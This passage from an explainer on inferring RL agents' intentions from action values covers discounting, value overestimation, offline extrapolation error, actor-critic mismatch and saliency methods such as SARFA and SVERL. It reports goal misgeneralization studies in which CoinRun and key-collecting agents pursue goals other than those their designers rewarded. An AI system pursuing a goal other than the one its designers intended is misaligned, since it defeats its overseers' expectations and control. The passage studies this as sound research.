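Waiting is worth γ times the value of the fork, so the gap between going left and waiting is (1 − γ) times that value. With γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.9. With γ = 0.99, going left is worth 9.9 and the gap is about 0.1. The second robot assigns a higher value to heading for the parcel but loses less by delaying, because each step of delay reduces that value by 1% instead of 10%.

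The same thing happens when an engineer makes the robot's decisions more frequent. Suppose the robot used to choose once a second and now chooses ten times a second. To keep the value of a reward one second away the same, the discount factor per step has to rise from 0.9 to about 0.99. Suppose also that the robot can turn around partway along a corridor:

| Decisions | Left | Wait | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
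| Once a second | 9 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Ten times a second | 9 | 8.91 | 8.81 |

Choosing "right" used to take the robot all the way to the charger. Now it takes the robot only a tenth of the way, and its best next move is to turn back, so the detour takes two tenths of a second in all. The gap between the values of left and right falls from 3.6 to 0.19, although the parcel, the charger and the corridors are the same as before. At β = 1, a softmax robot would choose left on its first step only 37% of the time, little better than chance. An observer who infers goals from softmax choices therefore gets less evidence from each step, and would be badly overconfident if they used the slower robot's gap of 3.6.

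If the robot chose a hundred times a second, the gaps would shrink about tenfold again. Gaps don't shrink this way when a move can't be undone. If the right-hand corridor began with a flight of stairs that would wreck the robot at the first step, the gap would be 9 however often the robot made decisions. So in an agent that acts many times a second, large gaps mostly mark the places where a single step does permanent damage. A summary that selects clips by value gaps would show the robot beside the stairs and leave out most of its trip to the parcel.

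### Won positions in chess

Action values can also reach the limit of their scale. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict action values for chess moves. For training data, they used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to rate every legal move in positions from 10 million games, producing about 15 billion ratings. The largest network plays the move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead, and reached grandmaster level against humans in fast online games.

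The action values are winning chances between 0% and 100%. Stockfish measures an advantage in *centipawns*, hundredths of a pawn, which Ruoss and colleagues convert with a standard formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

In an even position, gaining a pawn raises the winning chance from 50% to about 59%. For a player already 15 pawns ahead, another pawn adds only about 0.1 percentage points to a winning chance of 99.6%, a gap roughly 75 times smaller. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it gives no centipawn score, and Ruoss and colleagues record the winning chance as 100% whether the mate takes two moves or ten.

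As a result, the network plays indecisively when it is winning easily, and may choose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes the same weakness in a later model, which may "play aimlessly" when many moves have a winning chance of about 100%. Training that model to name the chess program's preferred move as well as the values let it finish its games.

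Each of the network's values is close to correct, since a player who makes one idle move can still force the win afterward. An observer who saw only the values might think that the network had stopped trying to win, or that none of its moves mattered. But the values assume good play later, and a player who keeps making idle moves never wins. Without discounting, the robot has the same problem. Going left and waiting are both worth 10, so a greedy robot that breaks the tie in favor of waiting will stand at the fork forever, even though it always takes an action with the highest value.

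In chess, idle moves can also turn a won game into a draw, because a player can claim a draw if the same position occurs three times. The network's input is only the current position, so its values can't reflect how close the game is to such a draw. Ruoss and colleagues needed a workaround for this.

### Which rewards fit the same values

With so many ways to change the numbers, one might wonder whether action values say anything definite about an agent's rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave various quantities the same. They assume a known environment with a finite number of states, and unlimited data. Three of the changes matter most here:

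| Change to the rewards | Action values | Advantages | Softmax policy (same β) | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reward between an action's possible results, with the same average | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential-based shaping | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Different | Different | Different | Same |

The first row is the only change that action values can't detect. An observer who has the full table of action values, and who knows the discount factor and where each action leads, can therefore calculate the average immediate reward of every action. This only requires turning the Bellman equation around:

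average reward = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

For the left turn, this gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and for delivering the parcel it gives 10 − 0 = 10. So we can work out where the reward comes from using the whole table and a map of the building, but not from a single value of 9.

The average can still hide which outcomes are rewarded. Suppose the recipient is at home for half of the robot's deliveries, and the robot leaves the parcel on the doorstep for the other half. The designer might give 10 points in both cases, or 20 for handing the parcel over in person and nothing for leaving it on the doorstep. Delivering is worth 10 either way, and every other action value stays the same too. A reader can't tell from the table whether the robot is rewarded for getting rid of parcels or for putting them in people's hands.

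The two reward functions could give different action values if the environment changed. If recipients were always at home, for example, delivering would be worth 10 under one and 20 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. Wherever an action's results differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old action values perfectly can imply any average reward in the new one. This undermines the use of action values to work out what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed, because guaranteeing an outcome changes the environment. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, the first row of the table no longer applies and the action values determine the rewards completely.

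The total rewards from actual runs would help in the doorstep case, because the robot would finish some runs with 20 points and others with none. Skalse and colleagues find that action values and run totals are ambiguous in different ways, so having both narrows the possibilities further than either alone.

### Equal values and opposite actions

Robots that behave differently can also assign the same value to a state. If the charger's reward is raised to 10, a robot that wants only the parcel and one that wants only the charger both value the fork at 9, but they turn in opposite directions. State values can't distinguish the two goals, but action values can, because turning left is worth 9 to the first robot and 0 to the second.

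*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can severely impair an agent. In the two-level agents it studies, a planner picks a nearby subgoal and passes a compressed code for it to a controller, which chooses the actions. Engineers usually train the code to predict state values, assuming that this preserves what the controller needs.

A simple counterexample is an agent on a number line that can step up or down by 1 and loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal. The state value depends only on the distance to the goal. A code that keeps the distance but drops the direction is therefore enough to predict the value perfectly, but it gives the controller the same input whether the goal is just above the agent or just below it.

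They call a code *value-sufficient* if the state and the code together determine the state value, and *action-sufficient* if, given the state and the code, knowing the actual goal would add nothing about the best action. They measure any shortfall as *mutual information*, the amount one thing reveals about another. For a value-sufficient code, the shortfall in action information is

I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

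where A is the best action, G the goal, S the state, V the state value and Z the code. The first term is what the goal reveals about the best action once the value is known, and the second is how much of that the code retains. If the two neighboring goals on the number line are equally likely, the first term is one bit. The distance code retains none of it, and a code that includes the direction retains all of it.

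Hyeon and colleagues tested this in a four-by-four grid where an agent moves a red and a blue cube to target squares. The grid is small enough to calculate all these quantities exactly. Across a large collection of codes, success depended much more on action information than on value information. A code that kept only the directions to the targets, not the distances, tended to succeed, while one that consisted of the exact state value did poorly.

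They then moved to simulated robot arms that learn from recorded data, and compared a code trained to predict values with one trained together with the controller:

| Task | Code trained on values | Code trained with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Cubes, from camera images | 5% | 53% |

The figures are success rates, averaged over eight training runs for each of the first three tasks and three runs for the last. On noisier data the gains were smaller, for example from 25% to 29% with two cubes. With three cubes, the value-trained code did worse than giving the controller the uncompressed subgoal, which succeeded 23% of the time. The two-level design wasn't always worthwhile, since a simpler agent without a planner succeeded 69% of the time with two cubes.

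Poor value estimates might have caused the failures, so Hyeon and colleagues checked how often the estimated value rose along the best path to the goal. It nearly always did, even in tasks where the controller with the value-trained code often failed despite being given perfect subgoals. An agent's estimated value can therefore rise steadily toward the goal even when its controller can't determine the goal's direction.

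## Learned values that are wrong

An agent that learns from experience only estimates its action values. After two runs, the robot's estimate for turning left was 2.25, while the correct value was 9. More training usually helps, but some errors are systematic, and some actions get too little training for their estimates to become reliable. An observer who infers intentions from a gap between action values needs to know how much each kind of error could have changed the gap. The observer also needs to know whether the error matters, because an agent can act on a wrong value just as deliberately as on a correct one.

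### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning updates an action value using the highest estimated action value in the next state, because the true values are unknown. An estimate is often the highest because it is too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the average size of this overestimation.

Suppose m actions all have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. The probability that one error is below x is (x + e)/2e, so the probability that all m are below x is that fraction to the power m. Write y for the fraction, so that x = e(2y − 1). The largest error then has density m·yᵐ⁻¹ in terms of y, and its average is

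∫ e(2y − 1) · m·yᵐ⁻¹ dy = e[2m/(m + 1) − 1] = e(m − 1)/(m + 1)

with y running from 0 to 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is too high by e/3 with two actions, e/2 with three and 0.89e with eighteen. The update then multiplies this excess by the discount factor and passes it back to the previous action.

The overestimate is largest when the actions have equal true values. At the fork, with errors of up to 1 either way, the highest estimate is too high by only about 0.06 on average, because the estimate for waiting seldom exceeds the one for going left, and the estimate for going right never does. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation robots to come close to the worst case, since many of their moves lead to equally good places. They expected a smaller effect in game-playing programs because a position usually has few good moves.

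The bias also affects some actions more than others. Turning left leads to the drop-off point, where the robot has only one action, so the bias doesn't raise the value of turning left. It does raise the value of waiting, which leads back to the fork, where the robot has three actions. If the best value at the fork were consistently 1.2 too high, waiting would seem worth 0.9 × 10.2 = 9.18, and the robot would wait instead of delivering. Thrun and Schwartz prove a general version for a path to a single reward of 1. If every update along the path overestimates by c, they expect Q-learning to fail when the discount factor exceeds 1/(1 + c).

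They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. With their best method of approximating the values, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With one of the less successful methods, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the robot could never earn more than 1.

### Double Q-learning

*Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) proposed keeping two sets of action values that learn from different experiences. The agent uses one set to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the agent picks waiting because the first set overvalues it by chance, the second set probably doesn't share that error.

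This removes the bias when actions are equally good, but otherwise it can make the estimate too low. At the fork, with errors of up to 1, the first table wrongly picks waiting about 15% of the time. The second table then gives waiting its true value of 8.1 on average, which pulls the estimate below 9:

| Average error in the best value | One table | Two tables |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good actions | +0.33 | 0 |
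| The fork | +0.06 | −0.14 |

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested whether DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, overestimates values in Atari games. They compared the network's average value estimate with the discounted reward the trained agent went on to collect. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, slightly in some and enormously in others. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as the overestimates rose sharply.

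Their remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. But overestimation didn't always do harm, since DQN played Pong optimally despite it. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if all the values were too high by the same amount, the agent's preferences wouldn't change.

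Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates in all of 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge, because the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. They trained two sets of values that share most of one network, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47. Two separate networks often underestimated, and played somewhat worse than the shared version but still better than Double DQN. An agent's skill therefore doesn't show whether its values are too high or too low.

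Recent theory supports this. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in a simple task with k actions and noisy rewards, Q-learning's average overestimate after n episodes is at least of the order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ measures the noise. Four times as much training would only halve that bound. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Donghwan Lee, 2026) derives separate limits on how slowly positive and negative errors shrink, with a tighter limit for negative errors. Lee calls this indirect evidence, since a difference between two upper limits needn't appear in any particular training run.

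### When errors are larger than the gap

For reading intentions, errors matter most when they change which action looks better. Suppose the robot's estimates for left and waiting have independent errors x and y, each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Waiting looks better when

8.1 + y > 9 + x, or y − x > 0.9

The possible pairs of errors fill a square with sides of 2 and an area of 4. The pairs that satisfy the inequality fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and an area of 1.1²/2 = 0.605. The order therefore reverses with probability 0.605/4, or about 15%. The order of left and right can't reverse, because their gap of 3.6 is larger than the two errors combined can be.

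The same noise can create an apparent preference between equally good actions. A greedy agent always picks the action with the higher estimate, so the gap in favor of its choice is never negative. If two actions have the same true value and errors of up to 1, the estimate for the chosen one will be higher by 0.67 on average. An observer who collects many such choices will find a consistent gap in favor of what the agent did, even though the choice made no difference.

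Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, asks why agents often act almost optimally while their values are still far off. With two actions, a greedy agent chooses correctly as long as each error is smaller than half the gap between the true values, and reducing the errors further doesn't change its choice. At the fork, errors below 0.45 can't make waiting look better than going left. If the gap is tiny, the agent may choose wrongly, but it loses little value when it does.

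Farahmand proves that, when small gaps between action values are rare, the reward an agent loses through bad choices shrinks faster than its value errors. In an example with a chain of 500 states and a discount factor of 0.95, the largest value error shrank in proportion to 0.95ᵏ after k rounds of calculation, and the lost reward roughly in proportion to 0.95¹·⁸⁵ᵏ. At those rates, 50 rounds cut the error to about 8% of its original size and the loss to under 1%. The theorem covers only tasks with two actions, but it is a good reason not to treat competent behavior as evidence of accurate values.

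### Learning rules that widen the gaps

Large gaps protect choices from errors, so an engineer may want to enlarge them. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) presents learning rules that lower the values of inferior actions but still lead to an optimal policy when the agent can store its values exactly.

One of these, the *consistent Bellman operator*, assumes that if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent will take that action again. Another, *advantage learning*, subtracts a fraction α of the current gap from an action's value at every update. If the true gap is g, the learned gap G settles where G = g + αG, so G = g/(1 − α). For the robot, these rules give:

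| Learning rule | Left | Wait | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Consistent operator | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Advantage learning, α = 0.5 | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

A greedy robot turns left under all three. Under the consistent operator, waiting has a value of zero because a robot that waits forever never delivers anything. The gap between turning left and waiting is ten times as large as before, and waiting now ranks below the charger. Even the ratio of two gaps in the same state changes, although it is unaffected by a change of reward units or potential-based shaping.

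Bellemare and colleagues tested advantage learning on 60 Atari games. It did significantly better than DQN in 37 and worse in one. In Space Invaders, it produced much wider gaps between action values and lower, more realistic state values. State values may therefore become more accurate while the values of rejected actions move further from the reward those actions would bring. An observer who doesn't know the learning rule could easily mistake the wider gaps for stronger reasons to act.

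### Actions the agent rarely tried

Every value gap depends on the value of an action the agent didn't take. If the agent has rarely taken that action, it has little evidence for its value. The problem is most severe in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and can't try actions itself.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. They prove that Q-learning with a table and a fixed record learns the correct values for a different environment, one in which any action missing from the record ends the run and gives a reward equal to that action's starting value in the table. Suppose the robot learns from a record in which every run turns left. If the table starts at zero, the value of going right stays at zero, and the gap between left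 and right is 9 instead of 3.6. If the entry for right starts at 20, it stays at 20, and the robot turns right. In both cases the gap depends on a starting value chosen before training.

A neural network estimates the values of actions it has not seen by generalizing from those it has. Fujimoto and colleagues studied this with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one controlled the robot while the data was collected. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. An agent that learned from an expert's record soon began to prefer actions the expert never took, because it had overestimated their values.

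*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows this problem with actions that are quantities, such as motor forces. The average size of the recorded actions was about 0.6 to 0.8, but the action with the highest learned value was almost always at the limit of what the robot could do, where nothing in the data constrained the values. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) notes that the errors also spread to familiar actions, because the agent uses extrapolated values when it updates earlier ones. According to *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025), giving some recorded examples more weight can't fix this, since a missing action has no examples to weight.

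An agent that can still explore corrects some of these errors. If it overestimates an unfamiliar action, it will try the action and lower its estimate. But a greedy agent may never retry an action it underestimates. Its learned values may therefore exaggerate how much better its usual actions are than the alternatives, and this is hardest to check where the agent acts most consistently.

Some offline methods make unfamiliar actions look bad on purpose. *Conservative Q-learning*, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data and slightly raises those of common ones. In its simplest form with a table, the penalty on an action is

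α × (μ/p − 1)

where p is the action's share of the record in that state, μ is how much the algorithm targets it, and α sets the overall strength. Suppose α is 0.1 and the algorithm targets all three actions at the fork equally, so μ is 1/3. (The full method targets actions with high values.) If 5% of the recorded choices at the fork are right turns, the value of going right falls from 5.4 to 4.83. If only 1% are, it falls to 2.17. Left rises to about 9.06 if it makes up nearly all the rest, so the gap is 4.2 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. The parcel and the charger haven't changed, and the difference comes entirely from how often somebody turned right in the past.

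Kumar and colleagues designed their method to keep the agent from overestimating its own performance, and they prove that it does so with a suitable penalty. They don't claim that the individual action values or the gaps between them are accurate. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) presents a more selective method, which is meant to separate beneficial unfamiliar actions from detrimental ones. As evidence, it reports that the agent's critic gives higher values to the actions classed as beneficial, but the critic's values for unfamiliar actions may be inaccurate.

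### Errors the agent acted on

Suppose the robot wrongly estimates the value of waiting at 9.3 instead of 8.1, and it waits. An observer needs that wrong estimate to explain the choice. If the observer used the correct value, the robot would seem to have chosen badly, when the error was in its estimate. Similarly, someone who walks to a shop to buy milk, unaware that it has closed down, still went there intending to buy milk.

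To infer what an agent was trying to do, an observer needs the action values the agent had when it chose. Later training may have changed them, so an observer who inspects the finished agent could be reading values that did not affect an earlier decision. The true values measure how much the decision really mattered, not the agent's intention.

Other errors don't change the choice. A greedy robot still turns left if its estimate for going right is 0 instead of 5.4. The observer then sees a gap of 9 instead of the real 3.6 and overestimates what the robot stood to lose. The error would slightly affect a softmax robot by making its occasional right turns even rarer.

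An error can also explain a choice without pointing to any intended outcome. Consider two robots that act on wrong values:

- The first learned its value for left before the building's managers moved the drop-off point. It turns left in order to deliver a parcel and fails.
- The second turns right because that entry in its table started at 20 and never changed. No experience of charging, or of anything else, went into the number.

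Both robots took the action they valued most. The first robot's value came from deliveries, so it was arguably trying to make one. No such argument applies to the second robot and the charger. An observer has to find out where the value came from to tell the two apart, for example from the training record or a belief map.

### Checking a value gap

The easiest check is whether a value is possible at all. The robot can't collect more than 10 in a run, so any estimate above 10 is wrong. The same check would have exposed the worst overestimates in Thrun and Schwartz's experiment.

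A better check is to compare the estimates with simulated returns. Van Hasselt et al. and Nagarajan et al. did this for the actions their agents took. Checking a value gap also requires returns for the rejected action, so the observer has to force that action once, let the agent continue with its own policy, and record the total discounted reward. In a noisy environment this takes many runs. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, measuring a gap of 0.9 to within a standard error of 0.3 takes about 560 runs for each action. Averaging over many states takes fewer runs but can hide errors, because values that are too high in some states can cancel values that are too low in others.

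Without a simulator, an observer can train an *ensemble*, several networks that differ in their random starting points or their data, and see how far they disagree. The error bar should be on the gap and not on the two values separately. Suppose five networks give these estimates for the fork:

| Network | Left | Wait | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 0.8 |
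| 4 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

The estimates for left have a standard deviation of 0.65 and those for waiting 0.58, but the standard deviation of the gap between them is only 0.1, because a network that overestimates one action here tends to overestimate the other. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the gap would be 0.87, which is too large to determine from the estimates which action is better.

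Agreement among the networks in an ensemble doesn't guarantee that their values are accurate, because the networks can share a bias. All five might overestimate waiting for the reason Thrun and Schwartz identified, or extrapolate in the same way to an action missing from their data. But *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reports that when an agent averages several sets of action values, the bias falls in inverse proportion to the number of sets. If an agent uses such an average to choose its actions, as Nagarajan and colleagues' agents do, the average is the value that reflects its intentions. If it uses only one network, the others help show whether that network's values are accurate, but they aren't part of the agent's reasons for acting.

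For an agent that stores its action values in a table, the number of times it has tried each action gives a rough error bar. Kumar and colleagues use the standard result that the sampling error in an update shrinks with the square root of that number. If the robot has turned left 900 times and right 9 times, and the outcomes are equally noisy, the error for right is about ten times as large. Nearly all the uncertainty in the gap between the two values then comes from the action it has rarely tried. Another thousand left turns would barely narrow the error bar on the gap, but a few dozen more right turns would cut it by more than half.

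## When the values do not drive the choice

Inferring an agent's goals from its action values assumes that the agent chose its action because of those values. If it didn't, the difference between the values can be accurate without explaining the choice. An agent that looks up its action values and takes the highest one meets this assumption on every move except the random ones it makes to explore. A trained actor-critic agent doesn't meet it, because it chooses actions without using its critic. The critic may correctly assign a higher value to a left turn than to the alternatives, yet play no part in the agent's choice to turn left.

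### Changing a value to see whether the action changes

The premise is easy to test in principle. Suppose someone lowers the robot's value for going left from 9 to 7 and leaves everything else alone, so that waiting, at 8.1, now has the highest value. The effect depends on how the robot chooses:

| Robot | Turns left before the change | Turns left after it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Greedy, but random a tenth of the time | 93% | 3% |
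| Softmax, β = 1 | 70% | 24% |
| Trained actor-critic | 98%, say | 98% |

The first three robots pass the test and the fourth fails it. Some programs with a critic would pass, such as those that use it to score positions while they search ahead. The critic helped train the fourth robot's actor, and if training resumed, the altered critic would start to change the actor again. The values therefore influenced the left turn through past training, but the robot did not use them when it chose to turn.

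To test whether the value drives the choice, the observer has to change the value alone. Hiding the parcel can make both the value of left and the frequency of left turns fall without either affecting the other, because an actor and a critic often share part of a network.

Passing the test also doesn't show what the value stands for. The robot whose entry for going right started at 20 and never changed would pass, because lowering the 20 would stop it from turning right. To connect a choice with the parcel, the observer also has to change what happens to the parcel and see whether the value changes.

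### When actor and critic come apart

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and then examined the agent's actor and critic separately.

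In the agent's training levels, the coin always lay next to the end wall. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these values would conclude that it was trying to reach the wall.

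They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had the same goal as the critic, the agent would stop at the wall, or return to it after passing through. Instead it kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. In a typical run, the critic's value peaked just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, that the critic had learned to value the wall, and that neither had learned to go for the coin.

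All three goals fit the training levels equally well. The run ended at the coin, so the agent had no experience beyond the wall that could have taught the actor to stop at the wall. An observer who watched the agent only in these levels would see the critic's value rise as the agent advanced, and would have no reason to doubt that the rising value explained the advance. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

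More varied training helped. The agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it randomly placed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to pursue keys for their own sake. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always needed more keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The extra keys were useless, and the delay reduced its discounted reward. An observer who knew only the reward function would have explained the detour as a way to open chests.

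Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence without looking at values. They compare the probability of the agent's path under a range of possible goals with its probability under a range of arbitrary rules for moving. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorized a single path, and moved at random when it started somewhere else, had a probability of 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

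### Explaining an estimate and explaining an act

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish between an agent's behavior, the outcome of that behavior, and a prediction of the outcome, such as a value estimate. People often confuse the three when they explain an agent. The paper's framework, SVERL, calculates how much each feature of a situation contributes to each one.

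SVERL divides the credit using *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. Suppose a parliament of 100 members has two parties with 49 seats each and a third with 2. Any two parties together have a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. In SVERL, features take the place of parties, and the method averages how much the result changes when the agent or observer learns each feature.

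One of their examples is a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and says 10 miles, and the second points left and says 2 miles. The car loses 1 point per move and gains 10 at its destination, so it expects 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route. The sign at the first junction gets this credit:

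| What SVERL explains | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior: the probability of turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: the points the car collects | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: the estimate of those points | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign makes the car turn right, but either turn would earn the same points. The sign lowers the estimate because it shows that the car is at the first junction, where 8 points remain, rather than the second. The features that led to the turn therefore lower the estimate, and you can't tell from the −0.25 why the car turned right.

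Tic-tac-toe is a clearer example of this. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and every state has a value of zero. In one state, the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent has to block. SVERL's explanation of the outcome gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, which show the agent where to play. Its explanation of the prediction gives every square zero, because the value never changes and so no square helps predict it.

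This example is a problem for reading intentions from a state value, but not from a gap between action values. If a loss is worth −1, blocking has an action value of 0 and every other move has a value of −1, so we can tell from the gap that the agent had to block. Beechey and colleagues say similar explanations could be developed for action values, but they focus on state values.

The two kinds of explanation can also have opposite signs when the feature does help the agent. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code is two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue gets a positive score for behavior and outcome, because it rules out two codes and leads to a sensible next guess. It gets a negative score for the prediction, because a different clue would have left only one possible code.

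SVERL's explanations of behavior can also credit features the agent doesn't use. The car's rule is to follow the sign's direction, yet the distance gets half the credit. SVERL needs an assumption about what the car would do if it could see only part of a sign. By default, it averages over the situations the car actually meets that match the visible part. Since only one sign says 10 miles, the distance is enough to identify the turn. If we instead assume that the car chooses at random when it can't see the direction, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. The default explanation therefore measures what a feature reveals about the action, which may differ from what the agent used. Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative that gives no credit to unused features, but it may depend on how the agent would act in situations that can't occur.

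Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. The largest example in the paper, a four-by-four game of Minesweeper, has 16 features, 65,536 combinations and about 175,000 states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a neural network to estimate the scores for every state at once, and can keep training it as the agent changes. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network would give the exact scores with the best settings. Outcomes are the hardest to handle, because hiding a feature can alter everything that happens afterward, so they train a separate value function that takes as input which features are hidden from the agent and in which state.

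### Maps of what a choice depends on

One way to make a saliency map is to remove part of an agent's input and see how its action values change. An earlier method, from Iyer and colleagues, scores each part by the change in the chosen action's value. In chess, this highlights the player's queen in almost any position, whether or not it influenced the choice of move, because losing the queen lowers the value of every move.

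Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, address this with a method called SARFA, which looks at the chosen action relative to the others. It first turns the action values into probabilities, using the softmax formula with β = 1, and measures how far the chosen action's probability falls when a feature is removed. Call this fall Δp. It then measures how much the other actions change relative to one another, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, and combines the two:

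K = 1 / (1 + D)

saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is high only if removing the feature hurts the chosen action in particular and leaves the balance among the others alone. For the robot's left turn, with values recalculated after each removal, the scores are:

| Removed | Left | Wait | Right | Saliency for turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 8.1 | 5.4 | |
| Parcel | 0 | 4.86 | 5.4 | 0.56 |
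| Charger | 9 | 8.1 | 0 | About 0 |

SARFA correctly picks out the parcel, but the second part of the formula lowers the parcel's score from 0.82. This happens because removing the parcel also makes waiting worse than going right, which SARFA treats as a sign that the parcel is less relevant to the left turn. But waiting was worth 8.1 only because the robot could deliver the parcel later. SARFA therefore gives a goal a lower score when several actions serve it. The scores also depend on the units of reward, since β is always 1.

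Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players of intermediate to strong club level, who solved 15 puzzles. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

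SARFA's maps helped, but the other two kinds were worse than no map. (The paper describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map, which its figures contradict.) In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA scored 0.92 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every important piece ranks above every unimportant one.

Both tests measure whether a map shows what matters for finding the right move, which may not be what determined the program's choice. Stockfish is a favorable case because it chooses by comparing the values of moves. The Atari agents in the paper were trained with A3C, an actor-critic method that learns a policy and state values but no action values. The formula must therefore have used other numbers, most likely the actor's scores. Examining those scores would be right, but it would explain the actor's preferences rather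 than a difference in expected reward.

SARFA also removes features one at a time, which Puri and colleagues warn can produce incorrect maps when features depend on each other. If either of two pieces is enough to make a move work, removing only one changes nothing, so SARFA highlights neither. The simplest test of intention had the same problem with Louis's two intended victims.

### Testing what the maps suggest

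People tend to read intentions into the areas that a saliency map highlights. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with any further experiment. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

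Atrey and colleagues tested three such stories by changing the game. The best known concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against rows of bricks. Good players open a tunnel at one side so that the ball can get behind the bricks. Saliency maps often light up around this tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew fainter when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the faded highlight. The highlight depended on where the tunnel was, so the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

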